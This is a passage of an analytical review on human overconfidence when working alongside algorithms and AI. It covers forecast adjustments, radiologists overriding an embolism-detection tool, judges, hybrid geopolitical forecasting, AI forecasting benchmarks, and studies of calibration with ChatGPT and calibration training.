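Suppose the system forecasts 100 units and the company sells 120. Any adjusted forecast between 100 and 140 is more accurate than the system's. A planner who expects a promotion to increase sales sharply and raises the forecast to 150 has adjusted it in the right direction, but her error is 30 units, compared with the system's 20.

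In three of the four companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to improve it more, while small ones often made it worse. This is partly because moving a forecast by two units can never bring it more than two units closer to the truth, but that does not explain why small adjustments did harm. A more likely reason is that planners make large changes when they know something specific, such as a big order missing from the system, and small changes when they have only a vague feeling about the product. If so, they make large changes for reasons like Meehl's broken leg and small ones for reasons like the sore ankle.

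Fildes and colleagues also found that upward adjustments were much less likely than downward ones to improve accuracy, and were more often in the wrong direction. They interpret this as a general bias towards optimism.

A planner can be too optimistic about sales without being overconfident, because she may still be quite unsure of her forecast. She may also enter a number she doesn't believe. If her managers blame her more for empty shelves than for unsold stock, or have set an ambitious sales target, she has a reason to raise the forecast whatever she expects. She might make small adjustments to show that she has reviewed the forecast. The sales figures can show that an adjustment made the forecast worse, but not why the planner made it.

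### When radiologists stop rejecting the AI

The largest of these studies outside business and the courts, *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026), examines an AI tool that checks chest scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. An American hospital system introduced the tool at eight sites between 2019 and 2022. The records cover 389 radiologists and about 117,000 scans from 2012 to 2024, but only 187 of the radiologists and 63,000 of the scans date from after the tool was introduced.

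When the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan up the radiologist's queue and shows an orange alert with the suspicious area highlighted. The radiologist makes the final diagnosis. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues extracted these diagnoses from the radiologists' written reports and compared them with the AI's predictions:

| | Share of scans |
|---|---|
| Both found a clot | 8.9% |
| Neither found a clot | 87.8% |
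| Only the AI found a clot | 1.7% |
| Only the radiologist found a clot | 1.6% |

The radiologists and the AI agreed on 96.7% of scans, but agreement would be high even by chance because clots are rare. Two readers who each flagged a random tenth of the scans as positive would agree on 82%. Radiologists rejected about 16% of the AI's positive results.

Radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's positive flags in the tool's first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. When the AI found no clot, they overruled it in only 2% to 3% of cases throughout.

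The fall in the rejection rate from 30% to 12% could be good or bad. Suppose the AI flags 100 scans and 88 of them really show a clot. Radiologists who reject 30 flags miss at least 18 clots, and would do much better if they learned to reject only the 12 false alarms. But if only 70 of the scans show a clot, radiologists who reject 30 may be right every time, and if they later reject only 12, they accept at least 18 false alarms. The researchers had no independent diagnosis to show which case is closer to the truth. They name both beneficial learning and automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and stop checking it, as possible explanations.

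Death rates among the patients stayed roughly the same after radiologists began using the tool, but this is weak evidence about the overrides. The radiologist and the AI disagreed on only about 3% of scans, so even a large change in how well radiologists handled those cases would be hard to see in the overall death rate.

Of the patients who had a scan with the AI, 3.8% had another within 30 days. Where only the radiologist had found a clot on the first scan, both the radiologist and the AI found none on the second in 54% of cases. Where the radiologist had rejected the AI's flag, both found none on the second scan in 65% of cases and both found a clot in 31%. Judging by the percentages, these groups contained only about 48 and 26 patients. Doctors order second scans for a reason, so these patients are not typical. Clots can also form between scans or dissolve with treatment, so a clear second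 scan doesn't prove that the first diagnosis was wrong.

Radiologists differed widely in how often they rejected the AI's flags. Five years after the tool arrived, the median radiologist rejected no positive flags in a year, while those at the 95th percentile rejected about 50%. Women rejected 12% on average and men 18%. Years of experience made no clear difference.

Some of this spread is probably due to chance. The median radiologist read about five of these scans a month and the AI flagged about one in nine, or roughly seven a year. Even if every radiologist had the same 16% chance of rejecting each flag, about 9% of those with seven flags would reject three or more. Differences between radiologists who read many scans would be more informative.

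A rejected flag may also not be a deliberate override. The alerts nearly always arrived after the radiologist had opened the scan, and the median radiologist moved the cursor over the AI's highlighted image for only about a third of them. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues divided the radiologists into four groups by how often they did this. Those who looked least (8% of alerts) and those who looked most (45%) both rejected about 19% of flags, compared with 9% in the group that looked at about a quarter. The researchers suggest that the first group ignored the alerts while the second examined them critically. If so, similar rejection rates can result from either inattention or careful review.

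### How much of this is overconfidence?

None of these four studies recorded how confident people were in their overrides, so none can show that their confidence exceeded their accuracy. A professional who overrides an algorithm because she thinks she is more likely to be right may judge herself correctly but underrate the algorithm. For example, if she knows she is right 70% of the time but thinks an algorithm with 80% accuracy is right only 60% of the time, she will wrongly override it. Someone who knows how accurate the algorithm is but overrates herself would make the same overrides.

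A professional may also override an algorithm even when she believes it is right. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. The results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can point out that the algorithm advised release.

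If judges fear blame, some will detain a defendant they consider fairly safe because a mistaken release would be embarrassing. Angelova and colleagues removed the effect of general caution by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. But a judge who is cautious only about certain defendants, such as those whose crimes would make the news, would still seem bad at judging risk.

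Overconfidence might explain why some judges did so much worse than others in the same court, which fear of blame does not easily explain. The weaker judges' overrides raised misconduct, yet these judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the stronger ones did. If they had cared only about misconduct and known how poor their overrides were, they would have followed the algorithm's ranking almost every time. But they had little chance to find out, because the defendants they detained could not prove them wrong, and when someone they had released was arrested again, the case usually went to another judge.

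## What do human forecasters add to machine forecasts of world events?

Adding people's forecasts to a machine's has usually improved accuracy, but only a little. Most of the evidence comes from machines that were less accurate than the best human forecasters. By autumn 2026, the best machines were roughly as accurate as those forecasters on standard questions, and there is little direct evidence on whether adding people's forecasts to theirs still helps.

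### Why world events are different

Someone forecasting whether a particular president will resign by June faces that question only once, whereas a radiologist sees hundreds of similar scans. The forecaster may wait months for the answer, and even then she learns little about her judgement, because 70% may have been a sensible forecast even if the president stays. She therefore has few chances to learn when she is more accurate than a machine. If she does override the machine, she also has to decide how far to move from its probability.

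Human forecasters' main advantage has been information that the algorithm lacks. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* calls the field unfriendly to algorithms because the data are hard to quantify and it is often unclear which past events resemble a new one. A model that only extrapolates from past oil prices can't account for a production cut announced this morning, but a person who reads the news can. Language models that search the web have since removed much of this advantage.

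### The hybrid forecasting competition

The largest experiments on combining human and machine forecasts come from a competition run by IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes one entry, SAGE. From April to November 2019, 547 online workers used SAGE to answer 398 forecasting questions on topics such as elections, exchange rates and disease outbreaks. A control group of 538 people from the same pool answered the questions on a separate website without machine forecasts.

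The researchers randomly divided the SAGE participants into three groups. The first saw charts of past data, the second also saw a statistical model's forecast, and the third could also adjust the model. Charts and forecasts were available for only 177 of the questions. The researchers used simple models that projected a series of numbers forward, because new kinds of question often arrived with only a few hours' notice.

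The researchers then combined everyone's forecasts. They gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected for overconfidence. On most questions with a data series, the machine's forecast counted as much as the forecasts of eight people of average skill.

SAGE's best official method had a Brier score of 0.3065, about 10% better than the best control method's 0.3398. (This version of the score runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better.) But SAGE's method also used the control group's forecasts, so it drew on about twice as many people. Benjamin and colleagues reconstructed where the advantage came from and found that the machine forecasts they added at the end accounted for very little of it.

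| Forecasts used | Share of SAGE's advantage |
|---|---|
| Control group, combined by SAGE's method | 31% |
| Control group and SAGE participants, combined by SAGE's method | 97% |
| The same, plus machine forecasts | 100% |

Machine forecasts may have contributed more than the last row suggests, because 357 of the SAGE participants could see them before making their own. On questions where the strongest model was available, the combined forecasts of people who could see a model's forecast scored 6% better than those of people who could not. Adding the machine forecasts directly improved scores by another 2% or 3%. None of these gains was statistically significant on its own.

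Individual participants gained less. Benjamin and colleagues adjusted the scores for each question's difficulty, so that zero is average and lower is better. The average was 0.039 for people who saw a fixed machine forecast and −0.021 for the control group. The researchers conclude that machine forecasts helped only skilled forecasters, because at the 25th percentile, where scores are good, people who saw the forecasts did better than the control group (−0.537 against −0.486). This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because scores varied more among people who saw the forecasts, and a wider spread improves the 25th percentile even if nobody used the forecasts well.

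On 153 questions, the best statistical model was more accurate than the average of people's forecasts and slightly less accurate than the best combination of them. The correlation between the model's scores and that combination's was only 0.3, so they tended to do badly on different questions. People and machines could therefore improve on each other's forecasts, but it was hard to know in advance on which questions. Late in the competition, the researchers trained a program to predict when a machine forecast would beat the combined human one. It achieved an area under the ROC curve of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance.

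### How far people moved towards the machine

Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, used an earlier round of the competition to estimate how much attention people paid to the machine. The participants were unpaid volunteers. All of them saw charts of past data, and a randomly chosen group also saw a statistical model's forecast. In the researchers' model:

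final forecast = α × own forecast + (1 − α) × machine forecast

The researchers had no record of what people would have forecast without the machine, so they estimated it from the group that saw only charts. The average weight on people's own forecasts, α, was 0.86, which left 14% for the machine's. Someone who would have said 60% and then saw a machine forecast of 80% would, on average, have moved to about 63%.

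Giving these machines little weight may have been reasonable, since their forecasts were no better than people's overall. In simulations, giving the machine more weight on every question helped where its forecast was good, but did at least as much harm where it was poor. People needed to know when to rely on the machine, and the more skilled half of the forecasters seem to have been better at this. Abeliuk and colleagues measured skill on 126 separate questions that had no machine forecasts. They measured how helpful a machine forecast was by the share of people in the charts-only group whose forecasts it beat. For each standard deviation increase in helpfulness, the more skilled half gave the machine 4.6 percentage points more weight, while the less skilled half gave it 1.5 points more, a change that could be due to chance.

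People also gave the machine more weight when it supported what they already believed, especially in the less skilled half. Abeliuk and colleagues point out that their method cannot distinguish confidence in oneself from distrust of the machine, because both bring α close to 1. The method also cannot show whether recognising a helpful forecast made people more accurate or whether more engaged people were better at both.

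Experts in forecasting can also adjust too much. In an interview quoted in Collins's *Philip Tetlock on messing with the algorithm*, Tetlock says he often changed an algorithm's forecasts and finished about 35th, but would have come second if he had left them alone. The algorithm combined other people's forecasts, so he was overruling their collective judgment too.

### Does it matter who gives the advice?

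Himmelstein and Budescu (2023) compared people's stated preferences for human or algorithmic advice with how they used the advice. Participants said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics. In a second study, they preferred advice that combined the two. But when they received advice on a forecast, these preferences made no difference to how persuasive it was. Its persuasiveness depended on how far it was from their own forecast and how confident the adviser was compared with them.

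*Effects of Hybridization on Trust in Forecasting Advice* (Himmelstein, 2022) reports that people in three earlier studies revised their forecasts only about half the time when given advice that would have improved their accuracy on average. The advice always came from the combined judgement of a crowd, but people resisted it about equally whether it was labelled as human, algorithmic or both. This fits overconfidence better than a dislike of algorithms, though some participants may not have known how good the advice was.

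*The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025) reported two experiments in which people chose their source of advice. They tended to choose combined human–algorithm advice when it was available, but this did not change how they revised their forecasts or make them more accurate. When advice cost them something, they asked for it more selectively and gained more from the advice they received.

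### Language models as assistants

Forecasters can discuss a question with a language model, whereas a statistical model only gives them a number. In *AI-augmented predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an assistant they could consult throughout. One version of the assistant followed the methods of superforecasters. Another was designed to be overconfident and to ignore base rates (how often similar events have happened). The control group had an older language model that gave no numerical forecasts.

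People with either of the newer assistants were 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group. One of the six questions had an outsized effect on the results. Without it, the gain was 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the overconfident one, but the researchers made this comparison only after seeing the data. They also found no consistent evidence that less skilled forecasters gained more.

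The overconfident assistant helped a surprising amount. It was still a much stronger model than the control group's, and any explicit forecast may have given people a useful starting point. But with only six questions, an assistant that pushes people towards extreme forecasts could do well just because it happened to be right about most of them. The experiment compares people with a good assistant to people with a poor one, so it measures how much a better assistant helps people. It doesn't show that they improved on what the assistant would have predicted by itself.

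### Combining forecasts made separately

A person doesn't have to decide how much to trust the machine if someone else combines the two forecasts. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), Halawi and colleagues built a system that searched for news and made forecasts with language models. Human crowds were more accurate than the system, but an average that gave the crowd four times as much weight improved the crowd's Brier score from 0.149 to 0.146. (Always saying 50% scores 0.25.) Where the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, an equal average improved the score from 0.240 to 0.237, which is only slightly better than always saying 50%.

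This shows what the machine added to people in 2024. To see when the weaker forecaster can help the stronger, whichever of them is human, suppose that *B* is the better forecaster's Brier score, *W* is the weaker one's, and *C* is the average product of their errors. (An error is the forecast minus the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0.) A result used by Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, can be written as:

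best weight for the weaker forecaster = (*B* − *C*) / (*B* + *W* − 2*C*)

improvement in the Brier score = (*B* − *C*)² / (*B* + *W* − 2*C*)

Suppose a machine scores 0.10 and a person scores 0.14. If *C* is 0.07, the person should get a weight of 30%, and the combined score is 0.091. If *C* is 0.09, because the two make more similar errors, her weight falls to about 17% and the combined score is 0.098. If *C* is 0.10, she should get no weight. A forecaster who is clearly worse than the machine can still improve the machine's forecasts, but only if her errors are different enough and someone knows roughly how much weight to give her.

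Tiwari and colleagues tested whether language models could improve existing forecasts on 4,974 questions. About 90% of these forecasts came from a prediction market or a crowd. After calibration, the best of the four models had a Brier score 25% worse than the existing forecasts. Yet adding the models to the calibrated forecasts, with weights learned from earlier questions, improved on those forecasts by 3.35% (95% confidence interval 1.80% to 4.90%). The models tended to change the forecast more where the market had little trading or the crowd was small. The models could not search for news, but they made their forecasts after the events, so the researchers could not completely rule out that the training data contained some of the answers.

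When Tiwari and colleagues showed a language model the existing forecast before it made its own, the possible gain from combining the two forecasts fell by about half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) found something similar on 31 questions. Language models became 17% to 28% more accurate when they saw the median forecast of a human crowd, but a simple average of separate human and machine forecasts was more accurate still. A forecaster who adjusts towards another forecast usually becomes more accurate, but her forecast then contains less information that the other one lacks. The same may have happened to the SAGE participants who saw the machine's forecast first.

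### How good are machine forecasters in late 2026?

Epoch AI explains that ForecastBench, a regularly updated test of machine forecasters, takes "market" questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and generates "dataset" questions automatically from databases of things such as share prices and armed conflicts. Earlier in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters led the best language models by 0.017 Brier points, about a year of model progress, and estimated that the models would catch up in November. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the models had probably caught up already.

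The superforecasters last made forecasts for the test in 2024, on different questions, so the institute has to adjust for how hard each set of questions was. It warns that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The human side of the comparison is also small. According to *The copier line*, an analysis of the scoring code, the superforecasters' result is based on 57 market questions and 521 dataset questions, and each set counts for half of the overall score.

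People had their clearest lead on those 57 questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* disputes claims of parity between people and AI that were based on a preliminary leaderboard. On another leaderboard, where 50 is an uninformed guess, superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions and the nearest AI scored 75.8. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but it is right that the two sides never answered the same questions.

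The forecasting site Metaculus has compared a team of the best bots with a team of professional forecasters on the same questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the results, in which a score below zero means the bots did worse.

| Quarter | Bots' score against the professionals | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
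| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |

The professionals beat the bots every time, and the bots showed no sign of catching up over that year. But the last of these comparisons is more than a year old. Metaculus (2026) said in February 2026, at the launch of its new FutureEval benchmark, that the professionals were still ahead, and projected that AI systems would pass them by mid-2027.

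An AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* in the Hindustan Times. AIs also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Hundreds of entrants had predicted the answers to questions such as whether an American state or an EU country would restrict the building of data centres.

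A public tournament is a weaker test than the matches against the professionals, because entrants choose whether to take part and the winner of a large field usually has luck as well as skill. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, written by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. Even so, three AIs in the top five would be hard to explain if machines were still far behind human forecasters.

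### Do people still improve on the best machines?

These comparisons don't directly show what people add to machine forecasts, because they test people against machines and don't measure how well the two could forecast together. They also don't fully separate people from machines. Telling the Future notes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information, so some of the "human" entries in the Cup probably relied partly on AI. A machine that looks up a market price is also using the forecasts of that market's traders.

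People could still improve on a machine's forecasts even if the two were equally accurate. In the formula above, if a person and a machine both score 0.10 and *C* is 0.08, an equal average of their forecasts scores 0.09. Averaging gains almost nothing if they make almost the same errors. The SAGE participants made very different errors from the machines partly because those machines were given only a series of numbers. Today's systems read the same news as people do, and more of it. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results published in Amharic. The errors of people and machines may therefore overlap more than they did in 2019, but the published rankings do not show by how much.

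People may keep an advantage longer on unusual types of question, such as conditional questions, which ask how one event would change the chance of another. An example is how an election result would affect the risk of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at these questions about a year earlier. The experts its writer spoke to thought machines were still worse than top superforecasters. This is an informed impression, and the institute is working on an experiment to measure the difference. Telling the Future adds that AI forecasters are sometimes too confident in their reasoning and miss connections that other forecasters would make, which a person checking their work might notice.

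None of these studies measured whether better-calibrated people add more to a machine forecast, so the answer is unknown. The closest evidence is from Abeliuk and colleagues, who found that skilled forecasters gave more weight to helpful machine forecasts. They measured skill by Brier scores, which reflect both calibration and discrimination, so either could explain the result.

What human forecasters add probably depends on who combines their forecasts with the machine's. If a forecaster decides for herself how far to move from the machine's forecast, overconfidence will make her move too far. If a program combines the forecasts, as in SAGE, it can use her record to correct for her overconfidence. Poor calibration then does much less harm, but the program cannot make up for poor discrimination.

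## Does working with AI change how well people judge themselves?

Working with an AI does not seem to make people much more overconfident. But it can change what their confidence depends on, so someone who judges herself accurately when working alone may not do so when an AI helps her.

Whether working with AI changes how well people judge themselves matters because the best evidence that self-knowledge helps people use an algorithm comes from tests they took without one. Caplin and colleagues measured calibration on photographs that people judged without seeing the AI's probabilities, and Martin measured it on radiologists' unassisted diagnoses. For example, a worker might be right on 65% of cases alone with an average confidence of 70%, which gives her a net confidence of +0.05. With an AI, she might be right on 75% of cases but have an average confidence of 90%, which raises her net confidence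 to +0.15. The test she took alone would not have detected this increase.

Once a worker has seen an AI's answer, her confidence may refer to her final answer, which is partly the AI's work, or to the answer she would have given alone. To decide whether to override the AI, she needs to judge the second.

### Logic problems with ChatGPT

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, gave 246 people in the United States 20 multiple-choice logic problems from the law school entrance test. Participants had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each problem. They rated their confidence in each answer on a slider from "unsure" to "certain", and at the end they estimated how many of the 20 they had got right. (The study appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2025 under the title *AI makes you smarter but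 none the wiser*. The figures here are from an earlier version.)

Participants working with ChatGPT got 13.0 problems right on average but thought they had got 16.5. Fernandes and colleagues compared them with 3,543 people who had averaged 9.5 on the same problems without help in a study by Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65, so participants did slightly worse than if they had copied its answer every time. Most (59%) described relying on it heavily, often by pasting in the question and accepting the answer.

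The older sample was not part of the same experiment, so it is a poor guide to how much these participants would have overestimated themselves without ChatGPT. A second study therefore included its own group without AI. The researchers also promised everyone a small bonus for estimating their score accurately, in case people in the first study had not bothered to think about their estimates.

| | Without AI (207 people) | With AI (245 people) |
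|---|---|---|
| Actual score out of 20 | 9.7 | 13.3 |
| Estimated score | 13.6 | 17.1 |
| Overestimation | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Mean confidence when right (0–100) | 78 | 86 |
| Mean confidence when wrong (0–100) | 73 | 83 |
| Area under the type 2 ROC curve | 0.61 | 0.62 |

People overestimated their scores just as much without ChatGPT as with it. ChatGPT raised actual and estimated scores by about the same amount, and people were equally poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones either way. The second study therefore does not support the title of Aalto University's news release, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*.

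The confidence ratings suggest that ChatGPT reduced overconfidence. If the slider is read as a percentage, average confidence exceeded accuracy by about 27 points without AI and about 18 points with it. These figures are rough because the slider did not ask for probabilities, but the hard-easy effect would also predict less overconfidence, since ChatGPT made the problems easier. The researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people recruited for the group without AI but only 5 of the 250 recruited for the group with it, mostly for finishing too quickly, so the remaining groups may differ in more than their use of ChatGPT.

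Participants overrated ChatGPT, which would lead a person who copied most of its answers to overrate her own score. In the first study, they thought ChatGPT alone would have got about 17.7 of the 20 problems right, some four too many, though a few impossible answers above 20 affect this average. Their average estimate of their own score without AI was 11.6 both before they started and after they had done 20 problems with ChatGPT. That is probably too high, given what unaided people score, but there is no sign that they had started to take credit for the AI's reasoning.

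Participants who rated their technical knowledge of AI higher also overestimated their scores more. The correlation was about 0.2 in both studies, so self-rated knowledge accounts for only about 4% of the variance in overestimation. General overconfidence could explain the correlation, since someone who overrates her score on a logic test may well overrate her knowledge of AI too. The researchers did not ask the second study's control group about AI, so we don't know whether people who rated their knowledge highly would have misjudged themselves just as much without using AI.

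### Did the Dunning-Kruger pattern disappear?

Fernandes and colleagues also claim that AI use cancels the Dunning-Kruger effect, the much-disputed tendency of the least skilled to overrate themselves most. The claim comes from a model in which each person has a hidden skill level *θ*:

expected actual score = 20 × Φ(*θ*)

expected estimate = 20 × Φ[(*θ* + *b*) / *σ*]

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into one half and larger numbers into shares closer to 1. The bias *b* is the same for everyone in a group, and a positive value means people overestimate themselves. The noise *σ* measures how loosely estimates follow skill. When *σ* is above 1, it pulls every estimate towards 10 out of 20, so the estimates of low and high scorers differ less than their scores do. Fernandes and colleagues count the effect as present only if *b* is above 0 and *σ* is above 1.

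In the first study, *σ* was 1.78 for the older sample without AI and 1.01 for people with ChatGPT. In the second, it was 1.53 without AI (95% interval 1.18 to 1.96) and 1.13 with it (0.93 to 1.36). The difference in bias was less consistent across the two studies. ChatGPT users had about twice the bias of the older sample in the first study but slightly less bias than the control group in the second, where the difference could easily be due to chance.

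The effect has disappeared only in the sense that *σ* is close to 1. The familiar pattern is still there in the scores of the first study's participants, all of whom used ChatGPT:

| | Lowest scorers (110) | Second group (59) | Third group (55) | Highest scorers (22) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 10.8 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
| Estimated score | 15.3 | 17.4 | 17.4 | 17.7 |
| Overestimation | 4.5 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

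In both studies, the lowest scorers overestimated themselves significantly more than the highest scorers did. This can happen in the model even when *σ* is exactly 1, because estimates can't exceed 20, which leaves high scorers less room to overestimate. With a bias of 0.63, for example, someone who scores 6 would estimate about 10.8, and someone who scores 14 would estimate about 17.5. Regression to the mean also adds to the pattern.

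It is also unclear whether the model measures the participants' skill or ChatGPT's. More than half of the participants in the first study scored 14, 15 or 16, and nobody scored higher, because most of them submitted much the same answers from ChatGPT. A weak reasoner and a strong one would look equally skilled if both copied everything. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that the AI may have made people equally skilled and equally unaware. Researchers would need to test participants' reasoning without AI first to find out whether weak reasoners judge their AI-assisted work less accurately than strong ones do.

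### People who ask for advice

Outside experiments, people usually decide for themselves whether to consult an AI. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) compared people who chose to see an AI's advice with people who received it at random. Participants wrote plans for four events, such as a camping trip and an office open day. Before and after writing each plan, they rated their confidence in their own planning from 1 to 7.

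In the first study, 200 people could ask to see a plan written by GPT-4, and they did so for 81% of the events. Those who were less confident in themselves asked more often. GPT-4 also scored the participants' own plans by the share of steps from a reference answer that each one contained. Plans by people who had asked to see GPT-4's plan contained 55% of the steps, and the other plans contained 27%.

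Among people who asked for AI advice, plans were about 2 percentage points less complete for each standard deviation increase in confidence. Among people who declined it, plans were about 2 points more complete, though this could be due to chance. The difference between the two groups was barely significant (p = 0.046). Colombatto and colleagues suggest that AI advice disrupts the match between people's confidence and their performance.

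But people reported their confidence in this analysis before they saw any advice, so the advice cannot have distorted it. The advice changed what made a plan score well. More than half of the plans by people who asked for advice were over 80% similar to the AI's, and copying a long, detailed plan was an easy way to include many steps. Confident people copied less, and a confident planner who trimmed the AI's plan or preferred her own ideas would lose points even if she was right that she was good at planning. Her self-assessment might be accurate for work on her own but a poor guide to how well she does with an AI.

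In the second study, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people either to see the AI's plan for the second and third events or to work alone throughout. This time, more confident people wrote more complete plans, and seeing the AI's plan did not significantly change this relationship (p = 0.154).

Self-selection is one likely reason for the different results. The first study compared people who wanted help with people who did not, and they probably differed in planning experience, effort and interest in the task. People who received advice at random also used it differently, with only 25% of their plans over 80% similar to the AI's, about half the share among people who had asked for it. Still, a p-value of 0.154 does not rule out a modest effect of exposure. Both studies tested whether more confident people did better. They did not measure calibration in the strict sense, because a rating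 from 1 to 7 is not a probability.

The second study offers only weak evidence that seeing advice boosts people's confidence in themselves, although Colombatto and colleagues conclude that it does. After the task, people of average initial confidence were equally confident whether or not they had seen the AI's plan (p = 0.999). Among those who had seen it, confidence afterwards depended a little less on initial confidence. Compared with similar people who had no advice, those who began with doubts ended up somewhat surer, and those who began sure ended up somewhat less sure. When everyone planned the last event without help, the two groups were equally confident. Like the people who solved logic problems with ChatGPT, those who had received advice did not seem to think better of their own abilities after using the AI.

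People who saw the AI's plans did check less carefully. The researchers had secretly deleted three steps from each plan, such as making a budget for a staff retreat. People who worked alone included about 25% of the deleted steps, and people who saw the AI's plan included about 18%.

### Confidence that drifts towards the AI's

The AI in these two experiments did not routinely state how confident it was. Many decision aids do, and people's own confidence tends to move towards the number they see. Psychologists first found this effect, called confidence alignment, between people working in pairs. When two people share how confident they are, their ratings become more alike, even if one is more accurate than the other.

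Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, tested whether people's confidence moves towards an AI's when they work with it. They asked 270 people to predict other people's incomes in three stages of 40 cases each. Participants worked alone in the first stage, with an AI that displayed its confidence in the second, and alone again in the third. Their confidence moved towards the AI's in the second stage and was still closer to it in the third than in the first. This alignment was weaker among participants who were told straight after each case whether they had been right.

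Some alignment is sensible. If an AI is unsure about a case, the case may be hard, and a person who felt certain should perhaps reconsider. Even the lasting change could come from learning how hard the task is in general. But a person who adopts the AI's confidence without becoming more accurate has changed her calibration for no good reason. Suppose she is right on 65% of cases and her average confidence is 70%. If she works with an AI that is usually 90% confident and moves halfway towards that level, her confidence rises to 80% and her net confidence rises from +0.05 to +0.15.

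The drift can also improve calibration by accident, if an overconfident person works with an AI that expresses less confidence. Many people are overconfident. *Beyond Awareness* (Cau and Spano, 2025) classed 90.6% of 128 participants as overconfident on the same kind of income task, and 0.8% as underconfident.

In Cau and Spano's second study, 159 people first judged 20 cases alone, with feedback. They then judged 20 more, either alone or with one of two kinds of AI assistance. People in one group gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then revise their own. Their confidence matched their accuracy more closely than it did for people working without AI. Cau and Spano attribute this to people agreeing too much with the AI, in both answers and confidence, rather than to better judgement of its advice.

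Someone who copies every answer and every probability from a well-calibrated AI will be just as well calibrated as the AI, even if she doesn't know which cases she could have got right alone. An employer who tested her calibration while she used the AI would be testing the AI's calibration. And if her confidence follows the AI's from case to case, comparing the two no longer helps to decide whose answer to use, because her confidence adds no separate information.

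### Longer explanations and the "decoupling" theory

Longer explanations can make people more confident in a language model's answers without making them better at telling the right ones from the wrong ones. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes this result from experiments with 301 participants that Steyvers and colleagues published in 2025. People who trust an AI more but are no better at spotting its errors will override it less often, including when it is wrong. Explanations can also help, however. In *Knowing (not) to know*, von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) found that explanations of an AI's logic improved people's metaknowledge.

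Koch also suggests that a fluent explanation makes people feel they understand the problem themselves. That is plausible, but the result he describes concerns confidence in the AI's answers rather than in one's own understanding.

His paper brings these and other studies together in a theory of "decoupling", but contains no new data. Without AI, a person's work usually reflects what she understands, so she can judge her ability partly by her work. AI can improve her work much faster than it improves her understanding. If she still judges herself by her work, she will overrate what she could do alone.

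The clearest support for the first half of this theory is a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues, which Koch cites. Some of its 994 students practised maths with a tutor built on GPT-4. Students who used a basic version of the tutor did 48% better than the control group during practice, but 17% worse on a later test without it. A student who judged her ability by her practice results would have been badly overconfident about the test.

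The second half has less support. Koch treats the study by Fernandes and colleagues as the central evidence that AI makes people judge themselves less accurately, but he relies on the comparison with the older sample. The second study directly compared people with and without ChatGPT, and both groups misjudged their scores equally. Participants in the first study also kept the same opinion of their unaided ability after an hour or less with ChatGPT, although it should have risen if the theory were right. Months of daily use might have a different effect, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test that.

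## What reduces the cost of overconfidence?

One way to reduce the harm from overconfidence is to help people judge their own accuracy better, through training, feedback or explanations. The other is to arrange the work so that less depends on that judgment, for example by having a program combine the person's answer with the algorithm's. Training often reduces overconfidence quickly, but it rarely makes people better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

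### Calibration training

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave participants 11 sessions of 200 questions each. After every session, they showed participants how their confidence compared with their accuracy and discussed the results with them for five to ten minutes. Participants became considerably better calibrated, and almost all of the improvement came right after the first session.

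The improvement in calibration carried over only modestly to several related tasks, and not at all to two others. An employer therefore can't count on a general-knowledge quiz to improve the calibration of radiologists or loan officers. Training them on past cases from their own work would be safer.

Better calibration also doesn't seem to bring better discrimination. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) describes a 1992 study by Benson and Önkal in which people forecast football games. Feedback on calibration made participants less overconfident, but they did not discriminate any better. This makes sense, because learning that you are overconfident doesn't help you know which team will win. Feedback on discrimination scores improved neither calibration nor discrimination.

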